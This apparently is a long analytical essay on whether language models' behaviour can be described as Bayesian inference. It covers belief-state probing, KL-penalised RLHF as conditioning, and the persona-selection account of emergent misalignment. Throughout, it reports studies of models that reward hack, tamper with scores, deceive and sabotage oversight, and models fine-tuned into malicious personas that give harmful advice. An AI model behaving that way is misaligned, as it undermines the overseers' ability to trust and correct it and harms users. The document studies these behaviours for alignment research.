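Belief states are much harder to identify in models trained on ordinary text, because nobody knows the text's hidden states. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, for groups of features that formed triangles or similar shapes. Such a shape may not represent a belief, since features that each respond to one kind of text could happen to fill out a triangle. If the shape does represent a mixture of possibilities, a point's position in it should predict the next word better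 than any single feature does.

Of 13 promising groups, 5 passed this test in at least one region of the shape, while none of the 3 randomly assembled groups did. Only one group also had some support from steering, and it seemed to distinguish first-, second- and third-person text. Its steering score was 0.42, not much higher than the best random group's 0.36, and it passed the prediction test only near the corners, where one possibility dominates. Levinson reasonably calls the evidence preliminary.

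Linear methods may also miss some beliefs. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that language models encode their posteriors about numerical data on curved surfaces in activation space, and argues that edits need to follow the curves. So far, the evidence for the mechanistic reading is strong in small transformers, reasonable in larger ones given artificial sequences, and thin for ordinary text.

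### A belief about an aim is not an aim

Where patching works, someone who knows the process and can read the network's belief state can predict its response to sequences that nobody has tried. If the process changes, the best guess is that the network will keep applying the old rules, as the transformers in the scrambled-label experiment did.

Belief states could also reveal what a network expects an agent to do. Suppose a network is predicting how Jack and a buyer will haggle over a bicycle, and it assigns a probability of 0.9 to Jack being in a hurry to sell. If we patch that probability to 0.1, the network should forecast higher asking prices. But this doesn't mean the network wants the bicycle sold or wants Jack to get a good price. Its training rewarded accurate forecasts, however the haggling ended.

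The distinction is harder to draw when the network writes Jack's messages. Its prediction of what Jack would say then becomes what Jack says, so a buyer would in effect be dealing with a seller who has an aim. One way to tell the difference is to change the evidence about Jack. If we add to an earlier message that he has all summer to find a buyer, the network's belief about his aim should change at once, but an aim of the network's own should not.

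To find a represented goal, researchers would need to change what the system pursues without changing its beliefs. Ada calls tails because she thinks heads has a probability of 0.18 and she wants to be right. If we patched her forecast to 0.82, she would call heads, but we would have changed only a belief. We would have evidence of a represented goal if altering some other state made her call heads while her forecast stayed at 0.18.

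A study of a maze-solving network shows how easy it is to confuse beliefs with goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that had been rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always near the top-right corner during training. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location. They could often make the agent head for a place they chose by changing one of 32,768 activations.

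Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal, and the channels do affect where the agent goes. But an agent whose goal is the cheese will also change direction if it is misled about where the cheese is. A clearer case of a goal representation would be a state that switched the agent between the cheese and the corner while those 11 channels continued to track the cheese correctly. Similarly, Arghal and colleagues could decode the target's approximate position from their grid-navigating language model, which is evidence that the model represents where the target is but leaves open why the model goes there.

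The coding model studied by Sen Sharma and colleagues comes closer. They had 250 attention heads read a substituted task description while the rest of the network read the original. In about 94% of cases, the model then wrote the step that the substituted description called for. This changed what the model set out to do without changing the program written so far. But the aim still came from the prompt, and models of this size didn't reliably hold to a sub-goal when the researchers put obstacles in the way. Stronger evidence would be a state that doesn't depend on instructions in the prompt and that leads the model to the same outcome by a new route when the usual one is blocked.

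## Fine-tuning on rewards described as Bayesian updating

Most of the transformers described so far were trained only to predict. Companies that turn a language model into a chatbot usually add *fine-tuning*, a further stage of training in which the model often writes answers and receives a reward for each one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward comes from a second network that has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer. RLHF seems more likely than training on prediction to give a model goals of its own, but the ideal result of one common version of RLHF has the form of a Bayesian posterior.

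### Reward as evidence

Suppose Kai asks a chatbot for its opinion of his short story. Before fine-tuning, the model gives a blunt review with probability 0.5, a balanced one with probability 0.3 and a glowing one with probability 0.2. Raters like praise, so these reviews earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A model that maximised its average reward would give a glowing review every time. To preserve some of the original model's variety, developers often add a penalty for departing from it. Training then tries to maximise

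J(π) = Σₓ π(x) r(x) − β Σₓ π(x) log[π(x)/π₀(x)]

Here π₀(x) and π(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after fine-tuning, and r(x) is its reward. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the original, and β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what the best possible model looks like. Define a new distribution

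π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log[π*(x)/π₀(x)] + β log Z. If we put this into J, the terms containing π₀ cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β Σₓ π(x) log[π(x)/π*(x)]

The remaining sum is the divergence of π from π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical, so π* is the one best solution. For Kai's chatbot, with β = 1, it works out as follows:

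| Review | Original probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Balanced | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Glowing | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

This model scores 1.03 on J. Leaving the original alone would score 0.70, and giving only glowing reviews would score 0.39.

The calculation multiplies a prior by a second factor and rescales, as Bayes' rule does. To turn the second factor into a likelihood, Korbak and colleagues imagine an event, "this answer is optimal", with probability exp(r(x)). A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards can't be positive. We therefore subtract 2 from each, which doesn't affect the result. The event then has probability 0.14 for a blunt review, 0.37 for a balanced one and 1 for a glowing one. Conditioning on it gives the same 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 as before. Halving β has the same effect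 as observing the event twice.

But the designers stipulate this event and nobody observes it, so the chatbot learns nothing about Kai's story from it. In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) describes the procedure as conditioning the original model on evidence about human preferences. That is slightly misleading, because someone who received such evidence would update the probabilities of hypotheses about what people prefer, whereas this procedure changes the probabilities of texts.

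### A different reward with the same result

We can't tell from the finished model what the raters rewarded. Suppose a second chatbot starts out giving the three reviews with equal probability, and its raters reward them with 0, 0.49 and 1.08. With β = 1, it also ends up giving them with probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. We get these rewards by adding β log π₀(x) to each of the first chatbot's rewards, then subtracting a constant so that the lowest is zero, which moves the first chatbot's prior into the reward. We could also move the reward into the prior by supposing that a third chatbot gave the reviews with these final probabilities from the start and never received any reward.

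This is the same ambiguity as with Cleo and Dan's priors and fines. It affects anyone who has only the finished model, but not developers who have kept the original model and the reward. Repeating the training with β = 0.5 would distinguish the first two chatbots, since the first would then give glowing reviews 80% of the time and the second 70%.

*Advantage Matching* (2026) points out that penalised training from a uniform starting point is the same as *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*. For a single choice, its solution is the exponential rule that described Fay's walk, except that β multiplied the value there and divides the reward here. So an observer who applied that rule to Kai's chatbot would conclude that a glowing review was worth 1.08 points more than a blunt one, about half the true difference.

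### What the theorem doesn't prove

Korbak and colleagues prove that the best distribution has a Bayesian form. Whether training finds this distribution depends on the network and the training method. A look-up table containing the numbers 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 would satisfy the theorem, so the theorem doesn't show that the finished model pursues the reward, in the sense that it would look for another way to get the reward if the usual one stopped working.

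*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) makes this separation unusually clear. It applies the same formula to whole sequences of actions without changing the language model's weights. The method runs several copies of the model on a task while a separate network estimates how much reward each copy will go on to earn. At intervals, it drops copies with low estimates and duplicates those with high ones. With enough copies, the surviving sequences approximate samples from the posterior.

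Hwang and colleagues tested this method on online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game. It did better than prompting alone and, with enough computation, better than a standard way of training a model on reward, even though the language model itself was unchanged. If anything here represents a goal, it is the separate network, because changing its estimates would change which outcomes the whole system selects.

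### When a prior is a preference

These methods belong to a wider framework called *control as inference*, which describes decision-making as inference in a probabilistic model of an agent, its preferences and its surroundings. We assume that the agent succeeds and infer what it probably did, instead of asking which action would yield the most reward.

This can go wrong when luck is involved. Suppose Lena can take a dollar or a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay two dollars or nothing. Both are worth a dollar on average, and we start by assuming she is equally likely to choose either. If we weight every outcome by exp(dollars) and rescale, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did with their urns, the probability that she takes the ticket rises from 50% to 61%, and the probability that a ticket wins rises from 50% to 88%. This changes the lottery's odds as though Lena could choose them. To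 avoid this, a designer has to hold those odds fixed and update only Lena's choice. The problem doesn't arise for Kai's chatbot, because the model writes the whole review itself.

*Active inference*, a framework associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, goes further in expressing preferences as probabilities. An agent has a model of itself and its surroundings, and it acts so that its observations match what the model makes probable. For example, a person's model might give a high probability to a body temperature near 37 degrees. This "prior" works as a goal, since she puts on a coat when she gets cold.

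We can't tell from a strong prior whether a system has a belief or a preference, but we can find out by seeing how it responds to contrary evidence. If Hugo's sister thinks he is in Naples and he keeps posting photos of paella, she should change her mind. A cold person also notices evidence that her temperature is below 37 degrees, but she responds by warming herself up, and 37 degrees stays the target.

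### The conditioning hypothesis

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask what kind of system RLHF produces. They suggest thinking of a language model before fine-tuning as a predictor of the text the world produces. A prompt then acts as a condition, and the model predicts what would follow if those words had appeared somewhere. Their *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* is that the fine-tuned model is still a predictor, but with a further condition built in, such as that raters approved of the text. They consider this "plausible, but uncertain".

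If the Bayesian description is right, Kai's chatbot is predicting a review that raters would like. Given an unfamiliar request, it should write what the original model would predict for an approved answer. Developers could make it safer by choosing rewards that correspond to a safer condition. But if fine-tuning has produced an agent that seeks high reward, changing the condition may not make it stop seeking it, and the agent might conceal what it is doing.

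Hubinger and colleagues raise two main doubts. The first is that, to predict people, a model needs machinery for working out how they pursue their goals. Fine-tuning might use that machinery to produce the model's own answers directly and discard the rest of the predictor. The second is that fine-tuning has to store its condition in the weights, whereas a prompt supplies it from outside. If the condition is complicated, a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what raters want might take less space. They think the hypothesis is more likely to be true if the outcome of training depends heavily on where it starts, because it starts from a predictor.

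Even if a model remains a predictor, it might not be conditioned on what its designers intended. Rewards for glowing reviews, for example, fit both a generous critic and a flatterer who wants the rater's approval. As a partial remedy, Hubinger and colleagues propose asking people how likely an answer is to have some property and using the logarithm of their estimate as the reward, which at least makes clear what the designers are conditioning on. If a rater thinks a review is 80% likely to be honest, the reward is log 0.8, and with β = 1 the formula multiplies the review's original probability by 0.8.

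Hubinger and colleagues also say that if Korbak and colleagues' result held in practice, a penalty would be an effective way to make sure that the hypothesis is true. This seems too strong, because the result is about the probabilities of answers to the prompts used in training. An agent that matched those probabilities only to avoid further changes to its weights would also satisfy the result, and could behave quite differently on other prompts.

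The hypothesis predicts that fine-tuning will not multiply any answer's probability by more than exp(R/β), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. Suppose the original model would tamper with the raters' scores once in a million opportunities. With rewards from 0 to 2 and β = 1, a model that acts as the original conditioned on high reward should tamper at most about seven times in a million. If it tampered one time in ten, we should stop describing it as a conditioned predictor.

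### How closely current training fits

Some developers leave the penalty out of *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, where a program checks each answer, though *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still calls it a standard component. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to zero, following other recent work. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics problems, gives limited memory as a reason for doing so, since the original model and the new one wouldn't both fit.

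A very small penalty has a different effect from no penalty at all. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses the case where answers either pass or fail. Suppose two correct answers have original probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and the wrong ones share the other 0.5. As the penalty weight β shrinks towards zero, the best distribution approaches 0.6 and 0.4 for the correct answers, which is the original model conditioned on being correct. When β is exactly zero, every mixture of the two correct answers is equally good, including always giving the same one. Training will still produce some distribution, but the Bayesian formula no longer predicts which one.

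Some training has a penalty but no fixed prior. In experiments that start from an untrained network, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises departures from a recent snapshot of the model. This keeps training stable. Without the penalty, one standard method got worse as training went on when rewards came only at the end of a task. But repeatedly updating from the latest snapshot counts the same reward more than once. If each round reached its own optimum, ten rounds with β = 1 would be equivalent to one round with β = 0.1, and Kai would get a glowing review more than 99.9% of the time.

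Even with a fixed prior, training can fail to reach the posterior. Dymetman shows this with a toy model that writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and passes if the first and last match. Each digit can depend only on the one before it, so the model can't represent the posterior exactly. After training with β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and with β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. Conditioning the original model on passing would have given about 49% to the six other passing sequences. The same limited model could have come much closer to that distribution, but the penalised reward was higher for passing more often than for preserving variety. Large language models can use much more of the preceding text, so they don't share this limitation, though Dymetman expects them to have others with similar effects.

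Research on real language models also finds a loss of variety. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the usual penalty discourages answers that the original model would rarely give, but doesn't directly discourage dropping answers that it often gave. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. They trained the models directly to match the original model conditioned on success, using error measures that penalise missing correct answers. One of their models was more likely to find at least one valid proof in 256 attempts than models trained with any other method they compared.

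However, a model can lose variety while still following Bayes' rule. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that common settings make the ideal distribution itself very narrow. With β = 0.001, which *Target Policy Optimization* used for a set of school mathematics problems, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by about 22,000. A model that always gave the better answer would follow the formula almost exactly.

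Success over many attempts is a better test. With pass-or-fail rewards, the formula makes every correct answer more likely, so the ideal model can't do worse than the original on any problem, however many attempts it gets. If the original model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, and conditioning on success could only raise this. Yet Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that such training often makes models worse over many attempts while improving their accuracy on a single one, and Dymetman notes that trained models sometimes fall below the original. Those models can't be at the Bayesian optimum on the problems where this happens. The theorem doesn't apply to problems outside the training set, but worse results there still count against the conditioning hypothesis, which is meant to describe how models generalise.

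Korbak and colleagues mention a 2022 RLHF experiment in which the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the original model, and they say the Bayesian view has yet to explain this. The formula gives the same relationship if the rewards of the original model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It then raises the average reward by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. Other kinds of training might produce a similar curve, so the match is only weak evidence that training follows the Bayesian path.

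Weak penalties also make the conditioning hypothesis less useful for predicting bad behaviour. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers grading programs that sometimes accept wrong answers, and notes that a penalty limits how far a model moves from the original but not in which direction. The penalty guarantees that the model will rarely exploit the program's errors only if the original model rarely did so and the limit is tight. With β = 0.001 and pass-or-fail rewards, an answer's probability could in principle grow by a factor of exp(1000), so even constant tampering with the scores would be compatible with the hypothesis.

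## Fine-tuning data as evidence about the assistant's character

According to the conditioning hypothesis, a fine-tuned chatbot still predicts text, but with a further condition built into its weights. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that this condition is mostly about what sort of character the chatbot is playing. Because characters have aims, we can use a posterior over characters to predict directly what a chatbot will try to do, unlike a posterior over coin biases or cities.

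### Which character would write this?

A *base model*, which is trained only to predict text, has to predict the words of many people and fictional characters. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, argue that it learns a large repertoire of personas by doing so.

To make a chatbot, developers set out each conversation as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the language model writes the Assistant's lines. The *persona selection model* holds that fine-tuning mainly refines the language model's picture of the Assistant, using personas it learned as a base model, and that the Assistant's traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves. To predict the effect of a training example, we ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training should make the Assistant more like that character:

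P(character | prompt, answer) ∝ P(answer | character, prompt) × P(character)

Suppose, for illustration, that the Assistant is malicious with probability 1% and well-meaning with probability 99%. A user asks for a program to store passwords, and the training answer contains a security hole that nobody asked for. If a malicious character is 50 times as likely to write this answer, the odds of malice rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34%. A second example of the same kind raises the probability to 96%. But if the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to practise finding the hole, and both characters would comply equally often, the same code would leave the probability of malice at 1%.

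### From insecure code to praising dictators

Jan Betley and colleagues had already found a similar effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rate depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, as the persona selection model would predict.

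Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice. This fits the theory, since an absurd answer could be a joke. But their grader also set absurd answers aside as incoherent, which may account for the difference.

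The reasoning model o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when it was trained with rewards for wrong answers, even though a reward carries much less information than a worked example of bad behaviour. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, however, became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight without becoming broadly misaligned.

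The theory covers harmless traits too. Marks and colleagues describe a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then gave 38 as the number of US states, which was correct in the late 19th century. Another model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model wrote in German when told to answer as Pangolin. If training adjusts the model's beliefs about a character, descriptions of the character should work as evidence, just as examples of its behaviour do.

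### Changing what the data imply

*Inoculation prompting* applies the second half of the password example. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, and remove it afterwards. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

The instruction has to describe the behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a general instruction and one that mentioned insecure code both protected models trained on insecure code. An irrelevant instruction did not, and neither did a placebo worded much like one that worked. This is good evidence that the instruction's meaning matters, because if the model had only learned to tie the behaviour to an unusual prompt, any extra text would have worked.

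Another experiment changed the likelihood without changing the behaviour in training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models became misaligned after learning to *reward hack*, or get rewards by cheating. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers also trained the models on documents that broke the conceptual link between reward hacking and bad behaviour. In the password example, this is like telling the model that well-meaning programmers leave security holes just as often as malicious ones, which would reduce the 50-to-1 ratio. The experiment therefore works much like a transfer test that the models passed.

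Models' behavior after training fits the theory less well. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on data that led them to identify as Adolf Hitler. They gave misaligned answers 11% of the time. Some models were trained with an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. With that instruction, they identified as Hitler 90% of the time. Without it, they never did, and they gave misaligned answers only 2% of the time. A well-meaning Assistant would also follow the instruction, so this result does not really count against the theory.

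A different instruction, to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 6%. But telling these models to "Adopt a HHH LLM character" made misalignment significantly more common, even though HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless. Perhaps the models responded more to the familiar wording about adopting a character than to the kind of character requested.

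Two later experiments support the same conclusion. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word for a "quarantine" setting in which bad behaviour was expected. Negating the instruction, as in "you are not in quarantine", often still brought the behaviour back, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt revived the behaviour more strongly when it produced internal activations closer to those of the training instruction. Similarity between activations predicted the effect better than similarity between the texts. Someone who had drawn the right conclusion from the training data would treat the negated instruction as a reason to behave normally. These models seem to have learned partly from the meaning of the instruction and partly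 by association with it.

### Persona features

If fine-tuning selects a persona from the base model, researchers should find some trace of that persona in the network. Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They trained it using the kind of text GPT-4o saw before fine-tuning. From its 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen after training on bad advice, then steered the model with each one.

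The most effective feature was one for a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Marks and colleagues note that the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which is where the persona should have come from if the theory is right.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated this with four smaller open models. Fine-tuning on harmful advice produced misaligned answers at most 35% of the time. Steering with a single feature produced them up to 62% of the time, and steering misaligned models in the opposite direction reduced the rate to as little as 1%. Only about a fifth of the features chosen as promising could induce misalignment, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

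Nadaf looked for the persona before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same response twice, after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless in one case and cautious in the other. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. The directions he found from these differences in four unrelated domains overlapped far more than chance would predict.

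Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The second result is more informative, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on, so it had nothing to generalise. Nadaf started from a model already fine-tuned as an assistant, so he can't say whether the directions came from the base model.

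These experiments support part of the mechanistic reading. The networks contain something like a representation of a bad character, and it affects their answers. Ehrlich and colleagues compared the strength of a feature with a posterior probability when they patched beliefs about two agents, but nobody made that comparison in these studies. A feature could control how nasty the answers are without encoding how probable it is that the Assistant is nasty.

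### Characters that don't hold together

A malicious character should be malicious in more than one way, and its description of itself should make some sense. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned copies of one model on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each copy 350 questions, ten times over, and counted the questions on which its worst answer was harmful. They also showed it descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which one it resembled:

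| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer | Said it resembled the misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the last three *inverted personas*. When they showed the insecure-code model its own answer next to an alternative, it picked out its own 97% of the time if that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was harmful.

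If we attribute the behaviour to a single malicious character, we can suppose that someone who hides security holes would also lie about it, but we still have to explain why someone who gives dangerous medical advice is so candid. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without much affecting those behind self-description. In their preliminary analysis, the model's activations encoded the two in almost unrelated directions. A theory of traits could still be right, but describing the Assistant as a villain is a poor way to predict what a model will do next.

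In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's general ability to play characters. They had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people, using ratings from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o gave a rating of 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent. Averaged across four model families, the paper's measure of consistency fell by 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code.

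The models showed no detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, so they had not simply become less capable. Bayesian updating about the Assistant would change the probability of each character, but it shouldn't change how a retired teacher answers a questionnaire. So something besides updating must have happened, although the figures for secure code suggest that much of the damage comes from fine-tuning in general.

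Vetter and colleagues tried to produce emergent misalignment from text written by people. They searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the misaligned features. Many of the pages they found were about villains, domination and manipulation. They turned these pages into answers and trained models on them, but the models mostly became incoherent instead of misaligned. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. Training on new questions and answers that another language model wrote based on the same pages produced misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, with much less incoherence. Questions and answers based on random pages produced misaligned answers about 4% of the time in the same model.

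A defender of the persona selection model could say that we should have expected this. A web page about a villain is written by a fan, so an Assistant that produces one is probably a fan too. This explanation is quite good, but if the villain pages had made the Assistant villainous, the same defender could have said that the pages made villains more probable.

### Does the theory predict, or only fit?

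Nobody has measured the theory's priors or likelihoods, so we can choose them to fit many different results. In the password example, two insecure answers made malice 96% probable. After 6,000 of them, the model should be certain that the Assistant is malicious, but GPT-4o misbehaved in only 20% of answers to the selected questions. One explanation is that even a malicious character usually behaves well. Another is that the model is only 20% sure of malice and a malicious character always misbehaves. If the prior probability of malice were 1%, each insecure answer would then have to be only about 1.0005 times as likely from a malicious character as from a non-malicious one. Both explanations give the same 20%, just as Cleo's beliefs and Dan's fines produced the same dives.

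The theory can also explain away some failures. Chatbots have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, an odd mistake for a knowledgeable person. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the limits of the language model, just as a character might misstate the boiling point of water because the novelist doesn't know it. That is plausible, but it means that strange behaviour counts against the theory only when we can rule out incompetence.

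Some predictions are less flexible. Nadaf contrasts the *inference* account, on which training data are evidence about an author, with an *accumulation* account, on which training changes whatever helps with the narrow task and some of those changes happen to affect other behaviour. The accounts differ on what happens when a fixed amount of bad data covers more subjects. On the inference account, a thousand bad medical answers might come from someone who is bad only at medicine, while the same number spread over medicine, finance, sport and code suggests someone who is bad in general. Nadaf found that spreading the data over four domains did increase broad misalignment, and by more than he could explain by adding up the separate effects.

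*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) starts from another prediction, that a base model should already contain the components of any persona that fine-tuning selects. It studies chatbots with hidden instructions, such as to work a love of owls into everything they write. It reports that base models detected intentions that models prompted to act as classifiers missed.

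Some rival explanations don't involve characters. Vetter and colleagues cite a geometric one, in which networks store many features in overlapping directions, so strengthening one feature also strengthens those that overlap with it. Harmful behaviour then spreads if the training data use features close to toxic ones. Costa and Vicente cite evidence that it may be easier for a network to become misaligned in general than to misbehave on only one subject. These explanations are partly compatible with the persona selection model, since a general character could be the easier solution and its traits could be overlapping features. But with them we could predict the spread of bad behaviour without treating the data as evidence about the assistant's character.

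A researcher could measure the likelihoods instead of guessing them. The base model assigns each training answer one probability after a description of a malicious assistant and another after a description of a well-meaning one, and the ratio of the two would replace the invented 50. The theory would then have to predict, before any training, which datasets would cause the most misalignment, and nobody could change the ratio afterwards to fit the results.

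### Is a training step a Bayesian update?

Even with the right likelihoods, the theory holds only if gradient training behaves something like Bayes' rule. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and slightly adjusts the network's weights in the direction that most reduces the loss. This differs from conditioning, but the results are sometimes close.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) showed that SGD with a constant step size can approximate sampling from a posterior over a network's weights if its settings are right. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the noise in the steps must be equally strong in every direction, stay the same throughout training, and have a particular overall strength. Ordinary SGD isn't designed to meet these conditions. *MCMC* (2025)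 explains that ordinary SGD looks for one good setting of the weights, and that researchers who want posterior samples add noise on purpose.

Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared SGD with Bayesian sampling. If we choose a network's weights at random many times and keep only the networks that fit the training data, the share of these that behave in a certain way on new data is the posterior probability of that behaviour. Mingard estimated these probabilities and found that they correlated strongly with how often SGD arrived at each behaviour. Smaller differences remained and depended on the training settings.

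This supports the idea that training favours what a Bayesian would favour, but only for networks that start from random weights. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, and the relevant hypotheses are the characters the assistant might have.

A toy version of the password example shows how the two can differ. Suppose the language model is a mixture of two characters, and training can change only the weight w on each. If we write the weights as exponentials of adjustable scores, rescaled to sum to one, a gradient step changes each character's score by

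step size × (posterior − w)

where the posterior is what Bayes' rule would give after this example. For the malicious character the bracket is 0.34 − 0.01 = 0.33, and for the well-meaning one it is −0.33. When the user has asked for insecure code, the posterior equals the prior, so nothing changes. The gradient therefore agrees with Bayes' rule about the direction, which is all that the basic account of inoculation needs.

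A single gradient step with a step size of 1 raises the probability of malice from 1% to 1.9%, whereas Bayes' rule raises it to 34%. A Bayesian would update on the example only once, but if we keep training on it, each step raises the probability again, towards 100%.

The order of the data also matters. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code by then training on 200 benign examples. If a malicious character writes good code half the time and a well-meaning one almost always does, 200 good answers should cancel only about 35 of the 6,000 insecure ones. Fine-tuning seems to give recent examples much more weight than old ones, like the discounting rule that fitted language models' forecasts of coin tosses.

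In a real network, training can also change the characters themselves. In the toy model, each character's share of this change is weighted by its posterior, and the well-meaning character's posterior is still 66%. So the network may partly learn that well-meaning assistants write insecure code. The result might look like one of Weckauff and colleagues' inverted personas, though nobody has shown that they arise this way.

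Nadaf measured the first step of fine-tuning in his 14-billion-parameter model. Insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly harder than the same code with a stated educational purpose. The difference was only about 7% of the push they shared, and ordinary benign chat pushed harder than either. If the step were an update about the assistant's character, benign chat should have pushed the other way. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on educational code. Betley and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-4o. Perhaps the stated purpose has less effect on smaller models.

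Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning *is* conditioning, and that seems right. Fine-tuning data shift the Assistant in roughly the direction the evidence would suggest, often enough to be useful, but Bayes' rule doesn't tell us how large the shift will be. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) instead offers a formal framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

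### Is anyone behind the character?

Even if we knew exactly what the Assistant wants, a chatbot could still surprise us if something else in the model also had aims. Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything else does, and describe a range of possible answers. At one end, the language model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and wants nothing itself. At the other, it is an alien creature, or "shoggoth", that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might stop doing so.

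Fine-tuning could produce a simple mechanism for switching personas. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who lies, or it could learn to switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a persona whose knowledge stops in 2020. Either way the model would deceive the user, but in the second case no character is lying, so a search for dishonest characters would find nothing.

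There is little evidence on whether fine-tuned models have goals of their own. Outside the chat format, they mostly behave like base models. Given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as though it were part of a computer file. A model with its own goals would presumably have done something more purposeful.

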